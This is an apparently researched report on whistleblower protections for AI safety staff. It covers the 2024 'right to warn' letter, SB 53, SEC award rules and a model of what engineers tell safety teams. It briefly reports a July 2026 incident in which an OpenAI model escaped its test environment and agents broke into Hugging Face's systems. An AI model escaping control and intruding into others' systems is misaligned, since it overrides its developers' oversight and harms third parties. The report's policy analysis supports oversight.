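# Disclosure rights and what safety staff are told

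## The dispute over a right to warn

Companies that build advanced AI models employ safety staff to assess or reduce the dangers of those models. Safety staff run tests before a release, advise on whether a launch should go ahead and look into incidents afterwards. They can do very little of this alone, because they can judge only what their colleagues show them. Engineers hold the training records and many of the test results, product managers know what will launch and when, and the team that runs a system is usually the first to notice when it misbehaves.

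Since 2024, people in and around the AI industry have argued about whether employees, including safety staff, should be protected when they disclose what they learn at work to outsiders. Supporters want this protection because few laws bind AI companies and outsiders see little of what happens inside them. Some people within the companies object that colleagues who expect exposure will stop sharing information with safety staff, who will then have little to disclose. This is a claim about how people behave at work, and other occupations have dealt with the same problem since long before AI companies existed.

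An oversight role is a job checking colleagues' work within an organisation. Safety staff hold one, and most large firms have others. Internal audit checks the organisation's controls and reports to its management and board. The compliance function checks that the organisation follows the law and its own rules. The risk function, often under a chief risk officer, measures and limits the risks that business units take. The reporting line and right of access matter a good deal for what people in these roles get to see. The reporting line is whom the role answers to, including who sets its pay, budget and tenure. A right of access is a formal entitlement to see records, systems or meetings without the consent of the people under review.

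A right to disclose protects its holder, by law or contract, from punishment for passing information on, but leaves them free to stay silent. A duty to disclose requires its holder to pass certain information to an authority or to a person in danger. External disclosure means passing information outside the organisation. Disclosure to a regulator differs from disclosure to the public because a regulator can keep the information secret. Withholding means that colleagues keep information from someone in an oversight role by not telling them, not showing them, or not writing it down. Not writing it down is the hardest to catch, because a right of access to records doesn't help if nobody made a record.

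### The letter and its fourth principle

The dispute began in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of silence or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The terms would have stopped them from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting there, refused to sign. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 to $2 million. OpenAI apologised and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

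On 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

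The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, but have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments. Employees could share it, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

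They asked companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, a signatory who had spent three years at OpenAI, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what kind of information each one covers. He relies on a distinction between confidential information, meaning anything nonpublic about the company, and the narrower class of trade secrets and intellectual property, which a rival could use to copy the company's systems.

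1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish critics through their equity. This covers opinions and public facts.
2. Companies would set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Confidential information could pass through it, and Saunders wanted the independent organisation to be under an obligation to protect what it received.
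3. Companies would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also take concerns to the public so long as trade secrets stayed safe.
4. Companies would not retaliate against current or former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused the dispute. Saunders reads it as covering all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. The signatories limited it by accepting that nobody should release confidential material unnecessarily, and that employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public. A company without such a process would therefore have given its staff permission to publish from the day it signed up.

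The letter also did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Saunders gave an example of proper use in which an employee reports a concern, gets no response within the 30 days company policy allows, and then talks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum. An employee who ignores a working process and posts an angry thread containing intellectual property would be abusing the principle. It is harder to judge a case in which the company responds but the employee thinks the response is worthless. Saunders wrote that companies should avoid retaliating against people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which seems to leave the decision, at least at first, with the employee.

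### Achiam's objection and the replies

Joshua Achiam, who had come to OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked largely on safety, objected to the breadth of the protection the letter sought. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his response to the signatories at length. Achiam called the spirit of the letter sensible, observed that most professions that manage risk end up with whistleblower protections of some kind, and said that such protections have to exist. But he wrote that confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in itself, however good the intentions of the person who releases it, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to release it on their own judgement. He thought a narrower request, for freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material, would have been enough.

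Achiam thought the letter would break what he called a "trust equilibrium" at AI companies. In his account, staff who feared catastrophe had constantly said so in public, and company leaders had tolerated and even supported this, although a business has plenty of reasons to dislike it. In exchange, the staff did not share confidential information. He argued that safety staff were also included in meetings and sensitive discussions because they were trusted. He doubted that product staff would include them if they announced that they would scuttle a launch, or disparage it afterwards, whenever they felt morally obliged to.

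Achiam's later career fits the position he took. Lü (2026) reports in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a Chinese news report, that OpenAI made him head of a new Mission Alignment team in September 2024, dissolved the team in February 2026 and moved him to a post with no say over launches, and that he announced his departure that July. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Achiam also signed a public letter in 2026 in which employees of the leading companies called for the ability to pace AI development. He was evidently willing to warn the public in a way his one rule allowed.

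Amanda Askell of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, disputed the part about meetings. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions on their own initiative to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop the launch, but they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models.

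This is one person's report from one company, and it does not fully answer the objection. Askell's colleagues accepted that she might hold up a launch, but she did not say they expected her to publish their confidential documents if she lost the argument. She also partly concedes Achiam's earlier point that access depends on trust when she mentions being trusted to be reasonable. Her account does show that someone can have the power to stop a launch and still be included in discussions. Achiam made a prediction but cited no cases to support it.

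The signatories answered that he had misread the purpose of the fourth principle. Saunders presented it as a fallback that nobody should need if the other channels are fair and responsive. He argued that companies have an incentive to design processes that keep everything quiet, and that the possibility of publication gives them a reason to build one that works. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, pointed to the company's own promises. OpenAI had a thorough written framework for testing dangerous abilities, he argued, but it faced great commercial pressure, and a team given too little time for the tests might have nobody to turn to except the company that had set the deadline. In written testimony to the US Senate in September 2024, Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and for legal protection, and attached the letter.

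It is hard to tell from what followed whether the pressure worked. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that OpenAI replied to the letter by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. AIWI notes that the hotline had opened in April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. AIWI objected that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that the policy leaves unclear how separate the process is from the legal department, human resources and executives. California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers in AI companies.

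Mowshowitz took a position between the two camps. He thought it was wrong to call the fourth principle carte blanche, but he also thought the principle went too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of publication would do a lot of damage. He preferred to secure the first three principles and leave extreme cases to conscience, with employees who were sure enough breaking the rule and accepting the consequences. He still considered protection against lawsuits and blackballing a reasonable minimum.

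Achiam's argument has a difficulty that neither side raised in these exchanges. The fourth principle covers all current and former employees, so a product manager who keeps the safety team out of a meeting is still sitting with engineers, designers and lawyers who have the same protection. Excluding safety staff lowers the risk of exposure only if they are more likely than the others to use that protection. They may be, since they understand the dangers best and some of them had just signed a public letter. But in that case colleagues partly fear the kind of person who takes a safety job, and that fear would remain if the right disappeared.

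The bargain Achiam described may also have been less comfortable than he made it sound. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote that she had wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies could trust her with confidential information. This supports Achiam's view that discretion helps people get access. But in the same statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, she said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people. Her reasons included confidentiality agreements and the informal ways companies can make life harder for critics or their friends. Mowshowitz also took Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being dismissed from OpenAI, after he had sent the board a memo on security, as a sign that the company had more than one red line.

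Where that line falls was in dispute again at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026) denied leaking and said their dealings with outsiders stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The three wrote that internal policies for that work were still taking shape as it went on. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who help AI whistleblowers, report in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Mikita Balesni says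 OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

That piece gives one side's account of a personnel matter, and OpenAI has published no further evidence for its own. Still, both sides agree that the issue was the handling of information. All three said in their defence that they had been doing their jobs, and none claimed a right to disclose. Safety staff can evidently lose management's trust over contact with outsiders even when nobody invokes a protected right. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for written rules on working with external organisations, so that employees don't have to guess what is allowed.

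### Three different fears

Achiam's imagined flag combines several things that a product team might dread, and they have different causes. One is external disclosure, in which the test result or the launch plan reaches a regulator or a newspaper. Another is a delayed or blocked launch, which can happen even if no information leaves the company. A third is embarrassment inside the company, when an engineer's manager learns from a safety report that the engineer cut a corner.

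Engineers may keep a bad result from a safety team because they fear external disclosure, a delayed launch or embarrassment. A right to disclose adds only to the first fear, which would exist anyway because people also leak without protection. The power to delay a launch comes from the company's own rules about who must sign off, and embarrassment depends on the reporting line and on who reads the reports. If a company abolished every disclosure right, its engineers would still have those reasons to keep a bad result from a safety team that can stop their launch. A disclosure right may make a delay more likely, because an employee who can safely threaten to publish has more leverage in an argument about a launch date. But that delay comes from the prospect of disclosure and should be counted as part of its effect.

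Evidence from other occupations needs the same sorting before it can count for or against Achiam. If staff hide mistakes from an internal auditor who may report only to management and the board, fear of press coverage is a poor explanation, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of a right to warn. A finding that clients tell a therapist less once the therapist may alert the police would be more relevant, because a therapist cannot block a launch or report to the client's manager. The best test of Achiam's prediction would compare oversight staff who have the same powers inside their organisations and differ only in whether they may safely disclose what they learn to outsiders.

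## Which safety and compliance staff may disclose, and to whom

Existing disclosure laws treat oversight staff differently from their colleagues, some more favorably and some less. California gives safety staff at AI companies a disclosure right that most of their colleagues lack. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people who report securities violations, but usually not if they work in compliance or internal audit.

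A right to disclose covers who may disclose what, and to whom, and some rights also carry a reward. All of these affect what a colleague has to fear. Suppose an engineer shows a bad test result to a safety tester. If the tester may give it to a newspaper without risk, the engineer has a good deal to worry about. If the tester may give it only to a state official who has to weigh trade secrets before passing it on, the engineer has less to worry about. If the law protects only reports of crimes and nobody has committed one, the engineer should have almost nothing to worry about. A reward also gives the engineer reason to suspect that the tester would profit from the engineer's trouble.

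### What SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

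California already protected any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 turned a large company's safety promises into legal duties, so any employee may now report a breach of them. For example, an engineer who knows that the company skipped a test required by its own framework can tell the state's Attorney General. This addresses much of Jacob Hilton's 2024 complaint that a safety team denied time for its tests might have nobody to turn to outside the company.

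SB 53 also allows "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", to report a danger that breaks no law.

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | A violation of law, including SB 53 | Also a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful |
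| Protected recipients | A government or law enforcement agency; a superior; a colleague with authority to investigate | For the lawful danger: the Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate |
| Anonymous internal channel | Access not guaranteed | Guaranteed at large frontier developers |

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count.

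The law lets covered employees report a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if no harm has occurred. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the law generally protects staff only once harm has occurred, but the text does not support that reading. Several of the incidents the law defines do involve actual harm, but those definitions determine who is a covered employee.

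None of these protections covers publication. The letter's fourth principle would have protected employees who went to the press after other processes failed. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that California does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Employees' reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A product manager therefore has little reason to expect SB 53 to make a launch plan public. Official consequences are also uncertain when a company has broken no law, because the Institute finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene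 in such cases.

The internal channel may worry an ordinary colleague more. Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An engineer who cut a corner could therefore be embarrassed in front of the board within three months, without any information leaving the company.

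Safety staff have reasons to be wary of the channel too. The Institute expects that companies could often identify who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and nothing explicitly forbids them from trying. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company punished them.

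A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what it should, makes false statements or ignores its own framework. That penalty doesn't apply to retaliation, for which the Institute gives a maximum fine of $10,000. An employee's lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court may also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when it decides whether to do so.

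SB 53 does much less to protect the colleagues a safety team relies on for information. California's general law protects an engineer outside the covered group who tells the safety team about a violation. If the same engineer reports a frightening result that breaks no law, SB 53 doesn't protect them, though it does protect safety staff who pass that information to the state.

### A reason to tell employees more

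The Institute for Law & AI also argues that a company has a reason to tell employees when it has reported an incident. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report an imminent danger within 24 hours may take the matter to the Attorney General. If the company did report it but told nobody inside, it risks a needless complaint and perhaps an investigation. This argument runs against Joshua Achiam's prediction, because it implies that a right to disclose leads a company to share more with its staff.

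The same reasoning should apply to other duties that employees can't see the company perform, such as the assessments in its framework. But this information is easy to share. Telling staff that it has filed a report burdens a company far less than showing them the test results behind it. The incentive also arises only when employees already know about the incident, and a company could respond by letting fewer of them find out.

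That response would be harder than it sounds because every employee may report a violation. Hiding the incident from the safety team alone would achieve little, since the company would also have to keep it from the engineers who discovered it. The larger difficulty is that the incentive the Institute describes affects management, which decides what to announce, whereas Achiam was worried about product staff deciding whom to invite to a meeting. A product manager doesn't face the consequences of an unnecessary call to the Attorney General. The Institute's argument is a plausible inference about incentives, but the Institute gives no example of a company that has behaved this way.

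### How wide the covered group should be

According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, until amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing later that month, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The maximum civil penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

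Critics thought SB 53's protections were too narrow. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address the incidents it defines. She also expected companies to dispute in court whether a risk met the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, because this would be hard to prove. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, were most concerned about outside organisations that test models, because drafters removed protection for them at the last minute and companies can still silence them with confidentiality agreements.

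The size of the group is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI notes that anyone working on information security could be called responsible for the risk that somebody steals a model. On that reading, the group might include a large share of a company's staff. But it might instead include only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended limiting the number of people who could expose secrets. Critics of the narrowed protection want more dangers to come to light. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if more people have the protection, more will use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

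Narrowing the group also gives managers more reason to exclude safety staff, an effect neither side discussed there. Keeping the safety team out of a meeting achieves little when everyone else in the room has the same right to disclose, as they would under the letter's fourth principle. Under SB 53, that right belongs mainly to safety staff in one case, a grave danger that breaks no law, so a manager who keeps covered employees away from such a result reduces the chance of a protected report. This incentive should seldom arise, because few test results will point to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the stakes are very high when it does.

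The law's notice requirement could make the difference between covered employees and other staff more visible. A company must either display a notice of these rights at work or send one to each covered employee every year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide which employees are covered, and so ends up with a list of them. A broad reading of "covered employee" would make the list long and the distinction less useful to anyone who wants to exclude safety staff.

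### Rewards for compliance and audit staff

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to pay awards to people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action that brings more than $1 million in penalties. In the release adopting its rules, the SEC (2011) generally excluded information from employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, whether they find the violation in a review or hear about it from a colleague. Similar exclusions cover outside firms hired for compliance work or internal investigations, as well as officers and directors who learn of misconduct from others or through the company's compliance processes.

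The SEC's main reason was that a reward might tempt these people to bypass the process they run. It did not want compliance staff "front running" an internal investigation by going to the regulator for money before the company could deal with the problem. This differs from Achiam's worry that colleagues would withhold things from oversight staff.

Several people who commented on the draft raised an objection closer to Achiam's. They wanted to bar outside advisers from rewards too, including consultants on pay, strategy, risk and ethics programmes, because companies would speak less candidly to an adviser who might be paid to report them. Those who asked for a broader exclusion included an association of company directors and a group of large companies, including Google and Microsoft. The SEC acknowledged that outside advisers are important but refused, reasoning that the exclusion would keep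 too many people with inside knowledge from coming forward. It gave special weight to confidentiality only for lawyers, reasoning that talking to a lawyer helps people comply with securities law. The companies had an obvious interest in fewer reports, so their letters are weak evidence that companies would be less candid.

The SEC also rejected commenters' requests to exclude staff in other control functions, such as risk, finance and technology, and limited the exclusion to what it considered the core of internal compliance. An ordinary risk analyst at a bank can therefore earn a reward in circumstances where a compliance officer can't. It would be useful to know whether traders tell the risk analyst less than they tell the compliance officer, though the two jobs also differ in other ways.

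Compliance and audit staff can still qualify for a reward under three exceptions. The first applies when they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The second applies when they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, for instance by destroying documents. The third applies once 120 days have passed since they took the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the employee learned the information.

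The draft had allowed a reward if the company acted in bad faith or did not disclose the information to the SEC within a "reasonable time". Commenters who disagreed on most other points complained that this was vague, and the SEC replaced the time limit with a fixed period of 120 days. The letter's fourth principle doesn't say who decides that an internal process has failed. The SEC's rule avoids that dispute because anyone can check whether 120 days have passed.

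A compliance officer who goes to the SEC on the first day may lose the reward but keeps protection from retaliation. The directors' association had asked the SEC to protect only people who qualify for an award, but the SEC declined. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. So a compliance officer who raises a problem internally and waits out the 120 days has to rely on other laws in the meantime, chiefly the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports at public companies. Legal protection is not always enough. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC announces rare reward to internal compliance whistleblower* quotes the SEC as saying that one recipient of $450,000 had "suffered unique hardships" after trying to work within the company's compliance structure.

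Unlike SB 53, the SEC's rules also give ordinary employees a financial incentive to report violations to compliance staff. An employee who reports internally can receive a larger award. If the company then investigates and reports itself, the employee gets credit for everything the company found. An employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally also keeps the date of the internal report, so they don't need to rush to the SEC before someone else does.

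The SEC rarely paid awards to compliance and audit staff at first. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery puts the first award at $300,000, for an employee whose company had taken no action within 120 days. By December 2020, the SEC had paid only four people with such duties, though its awards overall totaled more than $731 million. The fourth had reason to believe that the company would impede the investigation. Three people in compliance roles at a single company received awards in August 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021), and Zuckerman Law describes a $9 million award to someone in a compliance post in July 2023. These four later recipients all relied on the 120-day exception. The US commodities regulator has a similar rule and made its first award under it, of $1.25 million, in 2024, according to Atwood (2024).

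A banker today thus has some reason to think a compliance officer could profit from what the banker tells them. But under the exception that most of these awards relied on, the officer gets paid only if the company has had the information for 120 days, so the banker's main risk is that the officer will report a problem the company already knows about and has not fixed. The awards don't show whether bankers hold back, because they cover only cases in which the compliance officer found out.

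### Federal, European and other state rules

Other lawmakers have mostly avoided singling out safety staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or meet California's threshold of deaths or damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that "substantial and specific" comes from the law that has long protected federal workers. The bill covers internal and external reports and would prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

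The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, illustrates the difference between SB 53 and Grassley's bill. An employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government body might have had no protection under existing law. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. Grassley's bill would have protected any employee who reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill would also give safety staff and their colleagues the same right to report, which would remove the reason SB 53 may give a manager to withhold information from safety staff in particular.

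In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both versions were still proposals that August. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Federal law could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

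AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on advanced AI. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect people in AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI describes that law as broader than California's because it protects contractors and covers a serious danger to even one person.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports that a company has broken the Act, with protection scheduled to begin in August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors and people connected with them, such as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. It is narrower than SB 53 in that reports must concern a breach of the law, but it allows disclosure to a wider set of recipients. A person may publish if the authorities fail to act on a report within a set time, usually three months,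 or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. This provision is closer to the fourth principle than anything in SB 53. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, has opened its own channel for reports, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they find no comparable expertise at home.

There are no public figures yet on how often people have used SB 53's protections. The Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice, argues that California's early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. There may be few reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little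 or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Colleagues who share that view have less reason to fear what safety staff might tell the state.

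## How a colleague decides what to tell the safety team

An engineer who finds a worrying test result before a launch can take it to the safety team or keep it quiet. The safety team may give advice that helps the engineer avoid a worse problem later, but one of its members might also pass the result to someone outside the company. Keeping quiet avoids that risk, though somebody may later discover that the engineer knew about the result.

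A simple inequality describes the choice. The engineer shares the result when

b + pF > qL

Here b is the value of early advice to the engineer, p is the chance that someone discovers a hidden result, and F is the penalty for having hidden it. The chance that sharing the result leads to external disclosure is q, and L is what the engineer loses if it does. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

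Suppose that early advice is worth 2, that external disclosure would mean a loss of 100 for the engineer, and that nobody punishes hiding. If the chance of disclosure is 1%, sharing has an expected loss of 1, and the engineer shares. At 5% the expected loss is 5, and the engineer hides the result. Now add a 20% chance that hiding is discovered and a penalty of 20 if it is. Hiding then has an expected penalty of 4 and also forgoes advice worth 2, for a total loss of 6. This is more than the expected loss of 5 from sharing, so the engineer shares again. The engineer thinks disclosure is unlikely in all of these cases. When the possible loss is 50 times the value of the advice, a chance of disclosure just over 2% is enough to make an engineer who faces no penalty hide the result.

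The prospect of a delayed launch or an embarrassing conversation with a manager reduces b, the net value of talking to the safety team. If the engineer expects the team to cause a delay that lowers b by 3, b falls from 2 to minus 1. Without a penalty for hiding, the engineer then keeps quiet even when q is zero.

The chance q should also include only the added chance of disclosure that comes from sharing. If another engineer was going to leak the result anyway, telling the safety team adds nothing to the risk. Telling them may even reduce the risk, since a colleague who sees the safety team fix a problem has less reason to call a reporter.

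Joshua Achiam's prediction that product teams would shut out safety staff is a claim about q, the chance that safety staff pass a result on. A right to disclose makes it safer for them to do so, so q should rise. But the same right can also raise p, the chance that withholding is discovered, and F, the penalty for it, if employees may report that results were withheld from safety staff. Under SB 53, for example, a manager who withholds results that a large developer's published framework promises the safety team puts the company in breach of the law, and any employee may report it. In the example above, a right that raised q from 1% to 5% and changed nothing else would lead the engineer to stop sharing results with safety staff. If the right also brought a 20% chance of discovery and a penalty of 20, the engineer would keep sharing them.

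However, that penalty has to affect the person who makes the decision. SB 53 fines the company, and the fine affects a product manager only if the company responds by cutting a bonus or dismissing someone. A company that privately approves of the secrecy won't do either.

### The findings most likely to disappear

The engineer hides a result when L is larger than (b + pF) divided by q. So if everything else stays the same, the engineer hides the results that would do the most damage if made public.

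In an example with 100 findings, the engineer would lose 10 from the disclosure of each of 90 minor ones, 100 from each of nine serious ones and 1,000 from a single grave one. With b at 2, q at 5% and no penalty, the engineer shares any finding with a possible loss below 40, so the safety team sees the 90 minor ones. With the expected penalty of 4, the limit rises to 120 and the team sees 99. A company that measured openness by counting findings would record 99%, but the missing finding accounts for more than a third of the total possible loss and is probably the one the safety team most needed to see.

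This selection problem depends on b and F staying fixed as L grows, and they may not. Advice about a grave problem is usually worth more than advice about a small one. If its value were always 2% of the possible loss, the engineer's choice would depend only on whether q was below 2%, and the engineer would be no more likely to withhold grave findings than trivial ones. A company can also punish people more for hiding worse things, but only up to a point. When q is 5%, the engineer will disclose the finding with a possible loss of 1,000 only if the expected penalty exceeds 48. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty itself has to exceed 240, twelve times the figure that was enough before. Dismissal is the worst penalty most employers can impose, and the engineer might expect it anyway if the finding became public.

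SB 53 could make the problem worse, because the extra protection it gives safety staff raises q mainly for findings where L is already very large. But those findings go to officials rather than to a newspaper, which should make L smaller.

### Whether more action makes up for less sharing

Even if colleagues tell the safety team about fewer problems, the company may act on more of them overall. Suppose colleagues share 90% of the problems they find and the company acts on 30% of those. It then acts on 27% of all problems. A right to disclose gives safety staff more leverage, because managers know that staff may disclose a warning that was ignored. Say the company now acts on 50% of shared problems, but nervous colleagues share only 60%. The company then acts on 30% of all problems, slightly more than before. At that 50% rate, it acts on more problems than before as long as colleagues share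 more than 54% of them.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody deals with hidden problems, when engineers fix some of them without telling anyone. If they fix a tenth of what they hide, the totals become 28% before the right and 34% after it, and the right looks better.

A right to warn looks much worse if colleagues withhold the gravest problems. Suppose that ten of every 100 problems are grave and that colleagues originally share 90% of both kinds. The company acts on 24.3 ordinary problems and 2.7 grave ones. After the change, colleagues share 60 ordinary problems and no grave ones, so the company acts on 30 ordinary problems and never hears of the grave ones. The total rises from 27 to 30, but the right has still done harm if a grave problem matters more than about twice as much as an ordinary one, as it surely does with catastrophic risks. Showing whether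 colleagues share less than before would therefore not settle the argument over a right to warn. Either side would also need to know which findings colleagues had stopped sharing.

### Boards that advise and monitor

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a formal economic model of a similar choice, in which a chief executive decides how much to tell the company's board. The board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Revealing more brings better advice, but an informed board also monitors more intensively. An independent board is the tougher monitor, so the chief executive may be reluctant to tell it much. The paper concludes that a board friendly to management can be the best choice.

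Safety teams have the same two jobs. An engineer who brings them a problem gets help but also draws closer scrutiny of the work. Amanda Askell's account of being invited into launch discussions at Anthropic fits the model's favourable case.

The model only partly supports Achiam. The chief executive fears interference from the board itself, which can happen without any information leaving the company, so monitoring reduces b in the inequality but doesn't affect q. The model therefore implies that engineers may withhold information from a strict safety team even if it has no right to disclose anything, and may be open with an easygoing team even if it has full disclosure rights. It also shows only that a friendly board can be best. Such a board learns more but does less with what it learns, which is the same trade-off as in the break-even calculation, so the result depends on the numbers.

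Adams and Ferreira also use their model to compare companies that have one board with those that have two. This suggests a possible remedy in which one group advises engineers and another monitors them. An engineer could then ask for help without setting off a review, provided the advisers kept the conversation to themselves. That condition is a serious one for safety work, because the advisers might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to tell the people with the power to stop its launch.

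A chief executive can also keep a secret more easily than an engineer can. The board depends heavily on what the chief executive chooses to tell it, whereas an engineer's teammates usually know about a bad test result, as do the people who maintain the systems the test ran on.

### What banks tell their supervisors

Bank supervision is a closer parallel to the dispute over external disclosure. American supervisors examine every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones, and rate it from one (best) to five on matters such as its capital, management and asset quality. There is an obvious case for publishing the ratings, since they are expensive to produce and would interest anyone who lends to the bank or buys its shares. But Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that publication would make the information more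 expensive to collect.

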